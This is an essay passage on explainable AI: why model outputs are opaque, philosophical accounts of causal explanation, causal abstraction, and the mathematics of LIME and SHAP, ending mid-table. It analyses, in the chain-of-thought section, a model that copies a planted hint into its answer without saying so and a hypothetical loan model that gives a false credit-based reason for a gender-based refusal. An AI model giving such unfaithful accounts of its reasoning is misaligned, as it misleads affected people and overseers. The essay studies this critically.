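# Hidden causes in AI outputs, and whether opaque models can give explanations that users understand

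## What is hidden when an AI system gives an answer

Many AI systems give answers without showing what produced them. When a bank's software refuses a loan or a hospital's software places a patient in the low-risk group, the applicant or patient cannot see which facts counted or how much. An *opaque model* is one whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, because its owner keeps them secret, because people lack the technical knowledge to read the model, or because it is too large for anyone to read. Research that tries to explain the answers of such models is usually called explainable AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise as a formal field to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on the problem. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation in the same year, which gave companies a legal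 reason to take an interest.

An answer can come with a reason but no explanation. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They argue that this is a reason for the refusal, just as "because I said so" is a reason for a child to go without a second sweet, but it gives no insight into how the refusal came about.

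### From input to output

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its *parameters*. The input enters as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture or the age and temperature of a patient. In a neural network, the design behind most of today's large systems, these numbers pass through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is above zero:

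h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The next layer does the same with the previous layer's results. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the last layer produces ten numbers, one for each digit, and the digit with the largest number is the answer.

Each step here requires only school arithmetic, but the number of steps makes the calculation hard to follow. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, so a first layer of only 100 units has 78,400 weights. Large language models have billions of weights.

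These weights usually start as random numbers. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples. Engineers write this procedure but do not choose the weights by hand, so the rule that the finished network follows comes from the training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies in training, that these strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word, and that they arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

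The weights aren't labeled, either. If someone reorders ten units in one layer and moves their connections with them, the network still gives the same output for every input. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the same rule can be written as that many different arrangements of weights. Even a full record of the training would not be enough to explain them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of understanding a network's predictions from the difficulty of understanding how it learned. It traces the difficulty of understanding learning to properties that also limit what scientists understand about complex natural systems: tiny initial differences that can have large effects later, feedback, and parts whose effect depends on their surroundings.

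A *language model* is a network that works on text. Its basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. The program adds this prediction to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to build up a paragraph. Developers then use people's feedback on the answers to adjust the model further, so that it converses more naturally and gives fewer unsuitable replies.

Many recent systems write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links significant gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, to techniques that use more computing power on these steps. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model predicts each new word from the text so far. It also reads like an explanation, but the model produces it by the same word-by-word prediction as the answer, and nothing in that process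 guarantees that the steps identify what caused the answer.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces by examining the model after it has run. One common kind, the *feature attribution*, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, "existing debt" might get a large negative number. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £4,000 more a year. Both kinds are useful because they are shorter than the computation they describe, but they also leave parts of it out and so need to be checked against it.

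### Secrecy, expertise and scale

If the refused applicant demands to see the model, what happens next depends on why she could not see it before. The account of this opacity that researchers cite most is the sociologist Jenna Burrell's, published in 2016. As Besold and Uckelman summarise it, opacity can have three causes, alone or together. A company or state may conceal the system on purpose, to protect itself and perhaps to deceive. The person may lack the specialist skill of reading and writing code. Or the cause may be scale, because mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions does not match the way people reason and attach meaning to things.

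The applicant could meet all of these obstacles in turn. The bank first refuses to release the model. A court orders it to, and she receives files that she cannot read. She hires an engineer who can read all the code, but a separate file holds several million weights, none of which stands for anything he can name.

Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to AI governance. Disclosure ends secrecy but leaves the other two obstacles in place. An expert can supply the skill the applicant lacks, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many units, connections and weights to inspect fully. Anthropic, for example,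 holds every weight of its own models and employs people who know how to read them, so neither secrecy nor ignorance of code can explain its difficulty in understanding them.

Models other than neural networks can also be too large to understand. A flow chart of yes-or-no questions is among the most readable models when it has five branches, but no reader could understand one with five million.

Besold and Uckelman think that explanations built into a system could address opacity caused by missing skill or by scale, whereas secrecy can be hard to remove and in some cases should stay. A tax office that published its fraud checks, for example, would teach people how to pass them. In a dispute, however, secrecy and scale are harder to tell apart. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes opacity as a problem in which a party acting on behalf of others has an interest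 in hiding how it acts. The paper argues that those who make the decisions also choose the algorithm, so they control how opaque it is. It also argues that an opaque model often performs only slightly better than an explainable one, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even when nobody can explain the model technically. A bank that says its model is too complex to explain may therefore be describing the result of its own choice. Besold and Uckelman, writing in 2018, thought that giving up the opaque model would lose considerably more, so the strength of this criticism will depend on the task.

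### Two causal questions

Someone who asks why a model gave its answer may be asking about the model or about the world. A *cause of the output* is something in the input or inside the model that, if changed, would have changed the answer. A *cause in the world* is something that, if changed, would alter the outcome the model predicts, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient survives. Afroogh and colleagues note that in research on explainable AI, "explanation" generally concerns how a model works, not how the world works. People who receive these explanations have no reason to know that researchers use the word this way.

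Both kinds of cause can be tested with an *intervention*, which sets one factor to a chosen value, holds the others fixed, and looks for a change. This is easy to do with a model, since one can change the entry for income and run it again. Intervening in the world may be impossible or unethical. For example, a hospital cannot withhold treatment from patients at random to measure its effect.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a study from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who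 died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

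The team then gave up the neural networks. They assumed the networks had learned the same asthma pattern, though they could not see it in the weights, and they knew several ways to fix it. But they worried about other patterns that no readable rule had revealed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them.

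Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and 46 recorded features for each. This time they used a model built for reading. It adds up a score and converts it into a probability of death:

S = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature into points of risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model has 56 such terms, ten of them for pairs. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. The age curve contributes roughly −0.25 for a patient under 50 and +0.35 for a patient aged 85 or over. If all the other feature terms add up to zero, the younger patient's risk is 8 per cent and the older patient's is 14 per cent.

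The asthma pattern appeared again, and in this form anyone can state it exactly. Changing the entry for asthma from "no" to "yes", with the other 45 features unchanged, changes the score by f(1) − f(0), plus the change in any pair term that includes asthma. The asthma curve lowers the score, and this calculation is a complete account of what caused the output.

The dataset does not record why the patients with asthma survived. Its 46 features cover the patient's history, the physical examination, laboratory results and the chest X-ray, but not the care that followed, so inspecting the model could not have revealed intensive care as the cause. That explanation came from the doctors' judgement. In a later account of the same events, Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors reply that the rule is "probably" a true pattern. They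 also suggest that people with asthma benefit from paying more attention to their breathing and seeking help sooner. The dataset cannot show how much of the benefit came from early arrival and how much from intensive care.

The model also gave lower scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Scores were even lower for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, nobody measured. Doctors presumably don't order the test for people who look well, so the lower score doesn't mean that skipping the test makes anyone healthier. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs causally. They say the models explain their own predictions accurately but rest on correlation, and the graphs would change if someone added or removed a feature and retrained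 the model.

As Caruana observes, the asthma rule helps an insurer forecast more accurately how many patients will die under present care and how much money to set aside. But using the same prediction to decide which patients to admit is dangerous, because the decision would change the care that made the prediction accurate.

### What a score or a paragraph leaves out

An explanation can also be correct but leave out the *nuance*: how uncertain the answer is, where the rule has exceptions, and which factors matter only in combination. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave two patients similar probabilities, 0.9326 and 0.9264, and staff who saw only these scores would have missed how different the cases were. The first patient had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. The second had received a series of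 cancer drugs, which suggested aggressive chemotherapy for a disease that was not responding well.

The pneumonia model illustrates each kind of loss. Its risk curve drops for patients above the age of 100, but the data contain very few people over 95. The researchers trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the curve moved, and they think the drop is probably not real. Telling a 103-year-old patient that his age adds less risk than an age of 99 would describe the model accurately but omit that doubt. The important exception to the asthma rule is patients who do not get quick treatment, and the plan to treat low-risk patients at home would have created more of them. A single number cannot express the effect of age, because the youngest patients are at the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rises with age among the rest.

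Fluent prose can leave out as much information as a score does, and the loss is harder to see. Former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher raised this point early, in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023). They asked the ChatGPT of that time for six references on Kissinger's views about technology. All six looked plausible, but five were invented and the other was a real title with the wrong date. Nothing in the wording set the real one apart. The three writers expected authoritative-sounding text to strengthen people's habit of trusting machines too much, which was already familiar from simpler software.

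Their larger claim was that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". Enlightenment science, they wrote, advanced in steps that others could test and teach, whereas the new systems produce results by a process that is unknown and may always be. The essay expresses a worry, and its only experiment is a few conversations with the program. It also does not separate understanding how a system reaches a result from understanding why the result holds. The pneumonia case shows that these are different, because a doctor could understand every term of that model and still not know why the asthma patients lived.

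Besold and Uckelman require that an explanation be relevant to what the person wanted to know, be at least approximately true, and help the person act in a more informed way. The sentence "your history of asthma lowered your risk score" is true of the model, but a patient may well take it to mean that asthma protects her, which is false. Her doctor may understand it perfectly and still not know from it whether to admit her. Researchers therefore need evidence on three separate questions, namely whether the explanation is *faithful*, in that it correctly describes what caused the model's output, whether the person who receives it understands the model better as a result, and whether it helps that person make a good decision or object to a bad one.

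## Philosophical accounts of what an explanation must supply

Anyone who wants to test whether an explanation is faithful first needs an account of what counts as a cause. Philosophers have several, and they disagree even about very simple cases. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example with a bank whose whole rule fits in three lines. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit record only if he is a man, and it rejects everyone else outright:

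check = (gender is male)

check failed = check and (credit is bad)

loan = (gender is male) and not (check failed)

Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank's model rejects her application. Nothing about the model is hidden, but people can still disagree about why it rejected her.

### What would change

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an event means showing what it depended on. An explanation states how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on one factor and left the others alone, and the more of these what-if questions it answers, the better it is. The bank has only four kinds of applicant, so all the answers fit in a table.

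| Gender | Credit | Does the bank check credit? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female (Alice) | Bad | No | Refuse |
| Male | Bad | Yes | Refuse |
| Female | Good | No | Refuse |
| Male | Good | Yes | Lend |

If Alice were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her because it is bad. If her credit were good, the bank would still refuse her because she is a woman, without checking it. She would get the loan only if she were a man with good credit. Someone who knows this can predict how the bank will treat any applicant. But no one could tell from the pattern of decisions alone that Alice's credit played no part in her refusal.

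Nobody can write out such a table for a large model, but people with access to the model can change one entry and run the model again. A philosopher writing in The Conversation doubts that this explains anything. In the philosopher's example, a bank tests altered versions of Sara's loan application and finds that the smallest change that would have got her the loan is a higher income. The philosopher argues that such tests reveal only a correlation between income and credit score, so the bank may be wrong to tell Sara that low income was the reason.

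This seems too strong as a claim about the model. Staff who raise only the income entry and get a different answer have learned by experiment that the output depends on that entry. The objection is more convincing as a claim about the world. In real life, a higher income might also change Sara's savings and address, and the test gives no evidence that income affects whether she would repay.

It makes sense to talk about interventions on a bank's model because the model is a program on a computer as well as a mathematical function, and changing what the computer has in memory changes what it prints. This answers a different worry, that a trained model is a mathematical function and numbers do not cause other numbers.

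### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. One of its main findings is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else, typically something they had expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

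Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer should cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that the explainer then does not need to know all the causes of the fact. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. An animal needs several features to count as a beetle, but "it has six legs" is enough to answer why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider".

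The answer Alice gets depends on her foil. If she asks why the bank refused her but lent to her brother, who has good credit, the comparison does not single out gender or credit, because she differs from him in both. If she asks why the bank checked his credit but never looked at hers, the answer is her gender alone. If she asks why the bank refused her this year after lending to her last year, the relevant difference may be a change of policy. A bank can therefore choose the comparison that makes it look best, unless the applicant specifies one.

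Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and their choices are biased in predictable ways. People also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause. These findings make explaining a large model look more feasible, because the explainer can leave most of it out.

The explainer may leave out the wrong part. "Your credit record is poor" is short and true, and it sounds like a reason banks refuse people. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which gives reasons for thinking a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Bad credit could justify refusing Alice, but the bank never looked at it. Miller allows that persuading a person could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause when the aim is to win their trust. *Dear XAI Community, We Need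 to Talk!* (2023) rejects this aim. It argues that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and that researchers who design them to look intuitive end up fitting them to human expectations instead of to the model.

Some philosophers doubt that every explanation involves a contrast. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some questions have no foil, and that people ask them, typically out of curiosity, to learn an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can already deal with contrasts. Miller's practical advice still holds, since it helps to know what the person had expected. But one or two selected causes will not satisfy an auditor who wants to know everything that can lead this bank to refuse a loan.

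### When two causes would each have been enough

The everyday test of a cause is the "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. By this test, neither Alice's gender nor her credit caused the refusal, because she would still have been refused if only one of them had been different.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a simpler failure of the "but for" test. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither match caused it.

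Halpern and Pearl keep the what-if question but allow people to ask it under altered circumstances. In plain words, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- The event and the outcome both really happened.
- There is some way of setting the other factors under which the outcome depends on the event. With the event in place, those settings must not change the outcome or interfere with the process that led to it.
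- The event has no idle parts. Lighting a match while sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because the sneeze contributes nothing.

To test whether the first arsonist's match caused the fire, we suppose that the other arsonist stayed at home. Whether the forest burns then depends on the first match. This change is permitted because it does not put out the first arsonist's fire, so the first match counts as a cause. The other match counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

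A stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets people hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Urbaniak and colleagues apply it to Alice. She did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If that fact stays fixed and her gender changes to male, the third line of the program gives her the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. If her credit changes to good, the bank refuses her whatever else stays fixed, so her credit is not a cause.

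Philosophers call Alice's case *preemption*, because one route to the refusal shut off the other before it could operate. The forest fire is a case of *overdetermination*, in which both routes run to the end. Under the stricter definition, neither arsonist's match is a cause by itself, because removing it changes nothing while the other match still burns. Only the two matches together count as a cause, and each is part of it. The 2015 paper accepts this result and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under its definition.

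Responsibility can also come in degrees. Urbaniak and colleagues cite a measure by Chockler and Halpern:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other factors that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. For each arsonist, k is 1 because the other match must be removed, so each has a responsibility of one half. For Alice's gender, k is 0 because the outcome already depends on it, so its responsibility is 1.

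The verdict about Alice depends on a step inside the program. A rival bank could check credit first, and gender only when the credit is good. Like the first bank, it would lend only to men with good credit, so the two banks would give the same decision to every applicant. But by the same reasoning, the actual cause of Alice's refusal at the rival bank would be her bad credit, not her gender. Someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions could not tell which bank they were dealing with.

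Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model of a situation and not in another. They think the argument should then be about which model describes the situation better. They don't claim to have found the one correct definition, and Halpern (2015) admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, only that it is useful. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compares twelve formal definitions and recommends one that differs from Halpern's latest. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone can't match people's judgements about causes, and adds a theory of what normally happens. This would help explain the selection that Miller describes. For example, a forest fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people mention the match because the oxygen is always there.

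The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply, because it requires searching through the combinations of factors that could stay fixed. In a benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues with a limit of 60 minutes on cheap hardware, exact search failed at 17 variables. Their method samples combinations instead, and it identified the right causes 85 per cent of the time with 89 variables. It also needs a causal model of the system. Even a network that recognises handwritten digits has far more than 89 inputs, so researchers need a smaller description of what such a network does.

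### Leaving computations out

A *causal abstraction* of a network is a simpler causal model whose parts correspond to parts of the network and respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the idea as a theoretical basis for research that looks inside networks, and describe its goal as algorithms that people can understand and that are "faithful simplifications" of the low-level detail. Suppose that t translates a state of the network N into a state of the simple model M, and an intervention i on the network into the matching intervention on M. The abstraction is exact if, for every such intervention,

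t(result of N under i) = result of M under t(i)

A researcher gets the same answer by intervening on the network and translating the result into the simple model as by translating the intervention first and working out the result there.

A researcher studying a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, suspects that it first computes s = x + y and then adds z, and that a certain group of units holds s. She runs the network on 5, 3 and 9 and records the values in that group, which should represent 5 + 3 = 8. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 4, which normally gives 7, but replaces the group's values with the recorded ones. If she is right, the output will be 8 + 4 = 12. If it is still 7, those units do not hold s, even though her model of the network, (x + y) + z, always gives the right total.

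The same kind of test would distinguish the two banks if each ran a neural network instead of a three-line program. The Old Boys' Club program is a causal abstraction of its network only if something inside the network corresponds to "check failed" and changing it alters the decision as it would in the program.

This is also why an explanation need not mention every computation. The order of the units in a layer, for example, does not affect the output, so an explanation can omit it. A list of every multiplication would be accurate, but Alice could not tell from it whether her gender affected the output.

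Exact abstraction is hard to achieve in a large network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate abstraction, which requires a looser match between the simple model and the network. Researchers then have to specify how often the simple model may be wrong and on which inputs. A simplification that works for most applicants may fail for the one who asked for an explanation.

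### Four conditions for written reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to the steps that a language model writes before its answer. They count an explanation as faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output, and they divide this requirement into four conditions.

*Causal relevance* means each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant. *Causal dependence* means the answer comes from the written steps and nothing else. Barez and colleagues imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and adding a false hint that these add up to 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the written steps do not show the real reason for its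 answer. *Completeness* means the text includes all the critical causes, though it need not match the internal computation piece by piece. *Soundness* means the steps follow correct standards of reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The first claim seems more accurate. Suppose a language model handles the bank's loans and refuses Alice because she is a woman. If it writes "this applicant has bad credit, people with bad credit often default, so refuse", the explanation is false even though the reasoning is sound. Alice could use a faithful explanation, "this applicant is a woman, so refuse", to challenge the decision legally, despite its bad reasoning.

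The test for relevance is a version of "but for", so it has the same weakness. If a model writes two arguments and either would have been enough for its answer, reversing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. The test would then classify both as irrelevant, just as the simple test clears both arsonists. Researchers who use it need to alter steps in combination as well as one at a time.

### Stand-in models and invented reasons

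Many post-hoc explanations use a simpler model as a stand-in for the opaque one. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the opaque model's answer to each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

Critics object that this is rationalisation. The stand-in calculates differently from the original and sometimes gives a different answer, so the reasons drawn from it may have nothing to do with how the original works. Some, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude that people should use readable models in the first place.

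The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose work Barez and colleagues draw on, accepts both facts about stand-ins but denies that they rule out understanding, because scientific models have the same features. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Students who learn it still understand something about why pressure rises in a sealed container when it gets hot. Biologists likewise use models with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

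Fleisher argues that such falsehoods, which philosophers call *idealisations*, make a model simple enough to grasp. They can also signal that a factor makes no important difference, as when the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. And they can leave out real influences so that one pattern stands out. He thinks a stand-in such as LIME can do the same for an opaque model.

The comparison refutes the claim that a stand-in can never explain anything, but it also implies standards that a stand-in must meet. Physicists trust the gas law because it predicts measurements well, and they know roughly at what pressures and temperatures it fails. A stand-in would likewise need to predict the opaque model's answers on new inputs, have a known range within which it can be trusted, and leave out only what makes little difference to the question. Its reader must also know that it is a simplification.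 A physicist knows that the gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, but a loan applicant who sees a bar chart of weights may well take it for the bank's actual formula. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree about the same output, so many of their explanations may not yet meet these standards.

Matching the model's answers is not enough, as the Old Boys' Club Bank shows. Write 1 for male and 0 for female, and 1 for good credit and 0 for bad. Fitting a weighted sum to the four decisions by ordinary least squares gives

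score = −0.25 + 0.5 × gender + 0.5 × credit

If the stand-in lends whenever the score is above 0.5, it makes the same decision as the bank for every possible applicant. But it is a bad guide to why the bank refused Alice, because its two equal weights suggest that gender and credit counted equally against her. Urbaniak and colleagues report that SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, also tends to split the responsibility roughly evenly.

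Some researchers would judge an explanation less by how well it matches the model than by what people can do with it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues that an explanation is pointless if its users cannot understand it, but concedes that a wildly inaccurate or deceptive one might still be useful to them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studies explanations of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that a description of a model's internals can look transparent yet give users nothing they can apply to their task. It also warns against friendly stories that have little to do with what the model did, and holds that an explanation will disappoint if it is only faithful to the model or only useful to its users.

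For Alice, an explanation's usefulness depends on its faithfulness. "Improve your credit record" is easy to understand and tells her what to do, but if her credit record didn't cause the refusal, she could follow the advice for a year, apply again, and get the same refusal.

### The link between model and world

The accounts so far concern why a model gave its output, but scientists also use models to learn about the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it represents. In her view, a neural network's complexity or opacity does not limit how much people can understand with it. In later work, she adds that the model's inner details matter less than the high-level features it relies on. According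 to Jensen's (2026) summary of her position in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a model with a weak link can show only how something might come about.

If a bank's network predicted loan defaults well from borrowers' addresses, an economist who wanted to know why people default would learn little from reading all the network's weights, and more from studying whether factories had closed in the borrowers' districts.

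The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues partly supports Sullivan's view, since doctors had to supply the likely reason for the asthma pattern even though every term in the model was readable. But the researchers knew to ask about the pattern only because an earlier system had produced it as a readable rule. A readable model can therefore show which evidence is missing, even though it may not provide that evidence.

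Critics have also replied that Sullivan's claim fails if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain why it occurs, which is a stricter standard than using a model to learn about it. Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when a mistake would do more harm, users need stronger outside evidence for a model and more insight into how it works. But her argument is about causes in the world, so it offers little to Alice, who wants to know what caused the output.

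### Whether human reasons are any clearer

If Alice had dealt with a human loan officer, she might not have learned the real reason either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row, and strongly favoured the ones on the right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

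John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard to machines. Courts and customers accept reasons from judges and loan officers without asking what happened in their brains, so it seems unfair to ask for the inner workings of an algorithm. On this view, an AI system should explain itself as people do, by giving its aims and the facts it took into account.

*Dear XAI Community* replies that human failings do not justify accepting the same from AI, and that researchers should aim for explanations faithful to the process behind the decision. This higher standard is also easier to meet with a machine. A bank can rerun Alice's application as often as it likes with a single entry changed, while a loan officer who sees the same form twice will remember it. The stakes are also higher, because a single model may decide all of the bank's applications, and a hidden rule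 against women would then affect every woman who applies.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that demanding every internal step would be unreasonable, and causal abstraction gives a reason why it is also unnecessary. But the shoppers sincerely gave reasons that were wrong, so their case is a poor argument for trusting similar reasons from a language model. People may be inclined to trust such reasons anyway. Miller cites a suggestion by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so expect them to explain themselves in the terms used for human behaviour.

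## Mathematical limits on explaining a model from outside

A bank's application form with only 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled out in 1,048,576 ways, and nobody could read the bank's answers to all of them. Methods that explain a model from outside, using only its inputs and outputs, therefore compress many answers into a few numbers or a sentence. Mathematical proofs can show some of what a reader can and cannot recover from such a summary.

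### Dividing an output among the inputs

LIME, the stand-in method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, comes down to one formula. Write f for the opaque model, z for an altered copy of the input, and π(z) for the weight that the copy gets for its closeness to the original. LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible, usually with a penalty for complexity:

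Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model's score rises with income up to £50,000 and falls steeply after that. For an applicant who earns £45,000, LIME will give income a positive weight if the copies are similar to her, and perhaps a negative one if they vary widely.

Afroogh and colleagues also object that a stand-in that matched the opaque model completely would make that model no longer opaque, while any other stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But a statement such as "this model never uses gender" could be exactly true of a model without reproducing it, so it is still worth asking which true statements a reader can draw from an explanation.

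SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what he or she would add on joining, taken over every order in which the group could form. SHAP puts inputs in the place of members and the model's output in the place of the winnings. With n inputs, the share of input i is

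φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are fixed at their values in the case at hand. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

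φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

The shares always add up to the output for this case minus the average output. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so in practice programs estimate the shares from a sample of them.

### Credit for an input the model never uses

The formula doesn't specify how to treat the inputs outside S. For example, a model might have two yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0, and follow the rule f = 10·x₁, so that it receives x₂ but ignores it. In the data the two inputs are always equal, as if two boxes on a form recorded the same fact. Half the cases are (1,1) and half are (0,0). The case to explain is (1,1), which gives an output of 10. The average output is 5, which leaves 5 points to divide between the two inputs.

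Attribution by *intervention* fixes the inputs in S and draws the others from the data, ignoring any link between the two groups. If x₂ is fixed at 1, x₁ is still 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 5. Attribution by *conditioning* also fixes the inputs in S, but draws the others only from cases that match the fixed values. Every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the average output is 10.

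| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Conditioning gives half the credit to an input that could never change the output. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the underlying distinction, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, between observing X and setting X. Observing X shows which values of Y are statistically associated with it, while setting X shows how X affects Y. In the example, observing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, but setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁.

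Attribution by conditioning can help an auditor check whether a bank's decisions differ between neighbourhoods, even though its model never receives an address. It is unsuitable for someone like Alice, who wants to know what caused her refusal.

Attribution by intervention has a different weakness, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur. Suppose we change only the model's output for (0,1), setting it to −100. The new model still agrees with the original on every case in the data, but v({2}) falls from 5 to −45, and the attributions for (1,1) change from 5 and 0 to 30 and −25. Training does little to ensure sensible outputs for combinations absent from the training data, so odd outputs there can dominate the explanation of an ordinary case.

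### Different models with the same attribution

The choice between conditioning and intervention makes no difference if the inputs are independent. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each 1 half the time and have no connection with each other, and compare these two models:

f = 10·x₁·x₂

g = 7.5·x₁ + 7.5·x₂ − 5

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
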